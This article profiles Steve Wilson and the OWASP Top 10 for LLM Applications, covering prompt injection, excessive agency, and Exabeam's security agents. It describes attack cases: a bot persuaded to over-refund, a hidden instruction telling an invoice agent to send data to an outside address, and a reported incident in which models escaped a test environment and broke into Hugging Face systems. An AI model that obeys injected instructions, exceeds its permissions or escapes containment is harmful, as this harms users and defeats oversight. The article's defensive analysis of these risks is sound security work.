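The comparison with phishing can mislead if it suggests that a model understands a trick as a person would. Wilson also blurred his argument in June by saying that SQL injection had no real solution either. By the autumn, on What's the BUZZ?, he was calling it "well solved" and saying that it persisted because developers forgot to deal with it. That is a better contrast with prompt injection, and his main conclusion has held up well. Fortune (2025) reported in December OpenAI's view that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. CyberScoop reported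 that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubted that anyone could ever contain it as completely as SQL injection. OpenAI observed in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks increasingly resembled social engineering, the manipulation of people that includes phishing.

### Untrusted output and excessive agency

If nobody can guarantee that a model will resist an attack, other software shouldn't trust the model's output without checking it. Application security specialists draw a trust boundary between the parts of a system they control and input from outside, and they check everything that crosses it. Many developers were putting the LLM on the trusted side. Wilson wanted them to treat its output as untrusted, as they would text typed by a stranger.

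In The Application Security Podcast's *OWASP Top Ten for LLM Release*, Gavin Klondike, a security consultant who helped write the first two entries, gave the example of LangChain, a popular library for building LLM applications. LangChain had run a model's output as Python code, so an attacker could ask the model for a harmful command and have the application's computer carry it out.

A model's output can also be dangerous when no one has attacked the model. Wilson described coding assistants that made up the names of software packages. Attackers noticed which names came up often and published malicious packages under them for programmers to install. The advice to distrust output still stands. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reported that in December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was urging developers to design systems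 that limit the effect of compromised outputs. OWASP, however, moved the risk from second place in its 2023 list to tenth in the 2026 edition.

The damage a model's bad output can do depends on the model's permissions. The list covers this risk under "excessive agency," a term Wilson thought it might have introduced. In an example from version 0.5, a customer service bot can issue refunds, and its instructions limit each one to one month's fee, but a customer persuades it to refund 100 years of fees. A more strongly worded instruction might fail in the same way. Version 0.5 recommends putting the limit in the payment system, which would reject the refund even if the bot approved it.

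The same reasoning applies to an assistant that summarizes email. If it can only read the mailbox, a malicious message can't make it send spam. If it needs to send mail, the user can approve each message first. These measures make the assistant less convenient, and approval offers less protection when the user doesn't check each message carefully.

The group argued hotly over this entry, which some members said wasn't a security problem and others called the biggest one on the list. Wilson took it seriously because he thought these systems were fast and knowledgeable but had "less common sense than a two year old". He advised banks to start with small uses and public data, and thought it was probably a bad idea to let a chatbot move customers' money. The list's later editors treated the risk as more serious, and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* shows excessive agency in third place in 2026,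 up from eighth.

### Safety, regulation and a policy for employees

The dispute over excessive agency was part of a wider one about what counts as a vulnerability. Some of the draft's entries concerned human behavior more than OWASP entries usually did, and Wilson found himself talking about AI safety more often than AI security. His concerns included biased answers and breaches of privacy law as well as break-ins. For example, a company can delete a customer's record from a database, but he knew of no way to remove the data from a trained model. He predicted that safety and security would become very hard to distinguish.

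That prediction looks right, though later events went well beyond his examples. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how models broke out of a test environment while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills in-house, and got into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The incident was both a failure to control an AI system and a computer break-in.

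Wilson wanted governments and standards bodies to build on the list. The US Department of Health and Human Services had cited version 0.5 in a July advisory, before the list was finished. Wilson told Infosecurity Magazine that he was pleased with the European Union's approach to its AI Act, then still months from becoming law, because it focused on how people used the technology and did not dictate "brittle details" such as the size of models. He was fairly forgiving of OpenAI, whose staff he called brilliant at AI but less experienced in building software for large companies. He expected AI providers to become more open about their security problems.

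The OWASP list was for developers, but many companies were more worried about employees who pasted confidential material into ChatGPT. On July 11, 2023, Contrast published its internal AI policy for others to copy and adapt. According to Tech Newsday's *Contrast Security open source AI policy to protect privacy and security* (2023), the policy barred employees from letting public AI systems learn from the company's proprietary data or anyone else's. It also dealt with harmful AI-generated code and disputes over who owned software written with AI.

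Wilson said on What's the BUZZ? that he had put the policy together with David Lindner, Contrast's chief information security officer. But Contrast Security's *Contrast open sources Its Generative AI Policy to keep us all safe* names Lindner and Sharron Reed Gavin, the data privacy officer, as the policy's authors. Lindner thanked Wilson, Williams and Reed Gavin when he announced the policy in *Cybersecurity Insights with Contrast CISO David Lindner*, so Wilson evidently helped, though his account leaves out Reed Gavin.

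## Exabeam and the growth of the OWASP project, 2023 to 2026

Exabeam (2023) announced on November 14 that Wilson was joining from Contrast as chief product officer, three and a half months after the first full version of the LLM Top 10 came out. He would be in charge of product management and product marketing and report to the chief executive, Adam Geller, a former chief product officer.

Exabeam sells software to security operations centers, the teams that watch for attacks on an organization and investigate them. Its main product is a security information and event management system, or SIEM, which gathers logs from servers, laptops and cloud services so that analysts can search them together. These logs record events such as who signed in and from where. Exabeam adds user behavior analytics, as Citrix Analytics did. Customers can use the cloud version or run an older product, LogRhythm,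 on their own machines.

Wilson became chief AI and product officer on April 9, 2025. O'Malley (2025), by then chief executive, announced the change in *AI at the Core* and credited Wilson with Exabeam's latest AI products. Wilson wrote in the same post that the title mattered because it matched how the company already worked. He later told Frontier Enterprise that the other half of his job was using AI to change how Exabeam itself builds, sells and supports its software.

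*Exabeam adds AI tools for agentic security operations* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that he still had the title on October 2, 2026. That is the latest dated report of his post, so he very probably still holds it in December. OWASP's biography still lists his old title.

### What AI does in a security operations center

Wilson describes three stages in these teams' use of AI. The first used behavior analytics and similar special-purpose systems, which got better at detecting suspicious events over time. An analyst still had to investigate each detection and decide what to do, such as disabling an account or shutting down a laptop.

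Chat assistants, or copilots, came next, and Exabeam released one in 2024. Junior analysts could search the logs by asking a question in English, Japanese, Korean or Thai, without learning a query language. They could also ask the assistant to explain a case they would otherwise have passed to a senior colleague. Wilson says this reduced training time and the number of cases escalated.

Wilson had expected more of AI copilots in January 2024, when he predicted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Steve Wilson, Exabeam* (2024) that every analyst would have one and that this would "dramatically improve" the efficiency of security operations centers. By 2025 he thought it was wrong to give overwhelmed people tools that "sit idle until prompted". He attributed the change to what Exabeam had learned from its copilot and from conversations with heads of security. The industry had spent a decade improving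 detection, and the delay was now in investigation.

Suppose a team receives 60 detections a day and spends 40 minutes on each. That takes 40 hours, or five analysts' full shifts. Catching more attacks would make the queue longer unless the same improvement also removed false alarms. Investigating four times as fast would cut the work to 10 hours.

Exabeam responded in April 2025 with a set of AI agents called Nova. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, choosing and using tools as it goes. Nova's investigation agent starts as soon as a detection occurs. It gathers related detections and other relevant information in a case file, along with an account of what probably happened, the risks and suggested next steps. The analyst starts with this file rather than the raw logs, and judges whether it makes sense.

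Wilson told Frontier Enterprise that feedback showed investigations going three to five times faster. In October 2026 the company had a larger figure from its own security team. Lagonsin reported that the team found Nova triaged an average case in about 10 minutes, against five hours for a human analyst, a thirtyfold difference. The first figure describes analysts working with the agent's help, while the second seems to compare the agent with a person working alone. Both come from Exabeam, which sells Nova, and neither measures how often the agent's account of an incident was wrong. Accuracy matters more when analysts start from a summary, because a plausible summary gives them little reason to check the underlying logs.

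In Exabeam's own survey of security staff in Asia-Pacific and Japan, 71 percent of managers thought AI was raising productivity, but only 5 percent of analysts agreed. Wilson acknowledged the gap. He said managers were under pressure to adopt AI and had seen "amazing demonstrations by vendors", and that a good AI demo had never been easier to make. Analysts faced more attacks, more data and more security products, and felt as overwhelmed as ever. Early AI tools had improved detection but did not help with the work that took up most of their day.

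This explanation is reasonable, and rather candid for a vendor. It also supports the case for the product he was selling, an agent that does the investigating. If he is right, analysts who use such agents should answer the question very differently. Until someone asks them, the 5 percent figure is a useful check on the claims about speed.

Exabeam now monitors AI agents as well. Companies let agents use their systems much as employees do, and software that learns the habits of employees can try to learn those of agents. Exabeam expanded these products in July 2026, according to *Exabeam expands AI agent security tools with Claude* (Lagonsin, 2026). The October release put an agent's prompts, tool calls and actions on one timeline and added checks for rogue agents and gradual drift in behavior. An agent's normal behavior may be harder to define than an accountant's, though, because it can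 change suddenly when someone gives the agent a new task or model.

Wilson explains "agency" by comparing it to giving a lawyer the power to sign a contract for you. He has been selling software with more of that power while warning developers not to grant too much of it. These positions are compatible if the agent gathers evidence and a person makes the decisions, which is how he described the 2025 product. That division is becoming less clear, since Exabeam's current model has agents handling parts of "investigation and execution", though analysts keep control of decisions. In October Wilson said the next generation of security operations would depend on "how effectively people and AI agents work together".

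### The Developer's Playbook

Wilson was already writing *The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security* when he joined Exabeam. The company's announcement and his interview two months later both gave 2024 as the book's publication year. O'Reilly, the book's publisher, has a biography of him that uses his job title from before 2025 and lists an award for the book from Cyber Defense Magazine. According to the biography, his 11 patents are in cybersecurity, networking and the Internet of Things, which suggests that some date from his time at Citrix, where he was responsible for Internet of Things products.

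He explained the book's purpose in the January 2024 interview. He said prompt injection and copyright lawsuits were real dangers, but "the greatest risk is our overconfidence". Language models seem like magic, which makes people want to trust them, and he thought people trusted them more than was yet justified. He wanted developers to put guardrails around a model, limit its agency and teach users to recognize hallucinations, which are false statements that models present as fact.

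Wilson wanted readers to finish the book prepared for the drawbacks and confident enough to go ahead.

### One list becomes a project

The cover of the list's second edition, which OWASP called the 2025 edition, is dated November 18, 2024 (screenshot in Eric, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, 2026). A security blogger, chipkkang9, in *[AISec] OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, credits the edition to Wilson, Ads Dawson and many other contributors. Sandy Dunn and Rock Lambros explained the changes on ITSPmagazine's *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*. Lambros later led the 2026 edition with Wilson.

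By then the list was part of the much larger OWASP GenAI Security Project, which also publishes guidance on other parts of AI security. In December 2025 the project released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the LLM list is for a model that serves as one component of an application, while the agentic list is for a model that acts, with tools, memory that lasts between sessions and the ability to trigger events in other systems.

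OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) names Scott Clinton as the project's chair and co-founder, and Wilson as founder of the LLM Top 10 and a board member. ReversingLabs calls Wilson founder and co-chair of the whole project, but OWASP's own description is more reliable. The project also announced that it had passed 30,000 members on LinkedIn, a figure that, like the 2023 Slack total, indicates interest more than work done.

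The third edition came out on August 3 or 4, 2026. It is 122 pages long, up from 46, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). This is how the ten current risks have moved since the first full list:

| Risk in 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
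| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (model denial of service in 2023) | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation (overreliance in 2023) | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (system prompt leakage in 2025) | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Insecure plugin design and model theft no longer have separate entries, and the entry on unbounded consumption now includes copying models. Hidden context is anything the developer gives the model that users aren't supposed to see, such as instructions or descriptions of its tools. Many applications store documents in numerical form, as vectors and embeddings, so that a model can find the relevant ones. An attacker who tampers with that store can change what the model finds.

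### Ranking by vote and by incident

Expert judgment alone had decided the order of the earlier lists. For 2026 the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built text classifiers to sort the records into categories, and 6,639 records, or 86 percent, had enough detail to sort. The community vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The leaders kept the vote dominant because they didn't want a single noisy year of data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners.

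Wilson told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years the project had "enough data for it to really weigh into the decision making". He said the risks were purely theoretical when the list began.

The most awkward mismatch between the vote and the incident data was prompt injection. Practitioners ranked it first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the project's explanation, a "defense effect" in which companies fight injection so hard that few successful attacks reach a public database.

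This may well be right, but a low count can't prove it, because a risk that people had exaggerated would also produce few incidents. The count may also be low because prompt injection is often only the first step in an attack, so a classifier may file the incident under the result, such as a leak of confidential data. Tests on live systems would be better evidence than either the vote or the databases, since they could measure how often attempted injections succeed.

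The arithmetic is also less simple than the two weights suggest. If the project had just averaged each risk's positions using those weights, a risk that came first in the vote and eleventh in the incidents would have scored 3.5 (three-quarters of 1 plus a quarter of 11) and ranked below a risk that came second in both, which would have scored 2. Sensitive information disclosure, on which the vote and the incidents closely agreed, would probably have taken first place. Either the project combined scores that reflected how far ahead each risk was, or its leaders allowed for the defense effect. Invicti calls that effect the main reason prompt injection kept its place, whereas ReversingLabs reports that the weighting determined every position.

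Voters, by contrast, put misinformation near the bottom, though it ranked near the top in the incident data. It finally rose two places, to seventh. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* argues that security professionals think mostly about attackers, so they underrate failures in which a model is wrong and something downstream relies on it. That is a serious weakness in the vote. In an example from Invicti, a model invents a software flaw and an engineer spends three hours searching for it. An agent with access to live systems could do much more harm.

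Voting lets practitioners draw on their knowledge of attacks that companies never make public, and respond to a new kind of product before it has a record of failures. That makes a vote a reasonable way to decide what developers should prepare for. It is a poor measure of how often each problem occurs, though readers can easily mistake the list for one.

Both the vote and the incidents supported excessive agency's rise from sixth to third, so that result depends less on the ranking method. It rose mainly because companies had changed what they were building. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most early applications were chat windows or tools that did one thing. By 2026, many applications could remember earlier sessions, open files and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

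### Planning for a fooled model

The 2026 edition's central advice is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled". It advises developers to assume that an attack will sometimes succeed and to build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks. Wilson now says prompt injection is as unavoidable as death and taxes, and that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. He recalled that in 2023 it had seemed comparable to SQL injection, which people could largely avoid with enough care. The group may have thought so, but Wilson was more pessimistic and was already comparing it with phishing.

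*The hardest AI security problems...* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a column containing Wilson's practical suggestions. He recommends that developers give a model read-only tools instead of general-purpose connections, and that each request run with the permissions of the user who made it rather than the agent's broader ones. He also recommends placing a separate policy check between the model and whatever its output can affect, and having a person approve anything that is hard to reverse.

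Suppose a customer sends a message to an agent that answers questions about invoices, and the message hides an instruction to send every invoice to an outside address. If the agent has a general database connection and an email account, it might do so. If it has only the customer's own permissions and no tool for sending email, it can open only that customer's invoices and can't pass them on, even though the prompt injection has still worked on the model. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth made a similar point to ReversingLabs, describing the result as a log entry instead of a breach.

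Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees with the principle but expects the industry to misapply it. He told ReversingLabs that security teams would add more gates and approval steps, though an agent's behavior is new each time it runs and nobody can approve it in advance. He would prefer systems that notice failures quickly, find the cause and adapt. He also thinks an agent needs enough agency to repair itself, so restricting it could make it less secure.

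Better feedback would help with mistakes that an agent can undo, but it helps less after a payment has gone out or a confidential file has left the company. Limiting permissions also doesn't require anyone to predict what an agent will do, since a read-only tool can't change a record whatever the model outputs. Maccherone's argument about approval steps is stronger, because too many of them wear people down.

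### A vendor's executive and a sponsored project

Wilson helped lead the edition that moved excessive agency up to third place while he was a senior executive at a company that sells tools for monitoring agents. Constantin pointed out both roles and advised readers of his column to "read the column as both things at once".

Like Wilson, others involved in the project have something to sell. In its September 2026 announcement, the project welcomed the security companies F5 and WitnessAI as gold sponsors, and Evoke Security and Mondoo as silver sponsors. Trend Micro, an older supporter, also describes itself as a gold sponsor in *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* The project also publishes a directory of AI security products. Some of the coverage is not independent, since SC Media produced its article on the new list in partnership with the project. Companies outside the project have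 also used the list to promote their services. Citadelo's article ends by recommending penetration tests, and Mend.io's ends by recommending independent checks on AI-written code. Both companies sell the services they recommend.

There are some safeguards. OWASP is a non-profit and gives the list away. The project has disclosed how much weight it gives the vote and the incidents, and the incidents came from public databases that no sponsor controls. Those incidents supported excessive agency's rise on the list. A company can also follow Wilson's advice to remove an agent's unnecessary permissions without buying anything from Exabeam.

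Vendors could still influence the ranking in less obvious ways. People who work for security vendors may be more likely to join the project, and they may sincerely believe that the risks they deal with every day are the biggest ones. The incidents are a weak check on that because they carry only a quarter of the weight and the project's own classifiers sort them. A breakdown of the vote by type of employer would show whether people at vendors ranked the risks differently from people at the companies that have to defend themselves.
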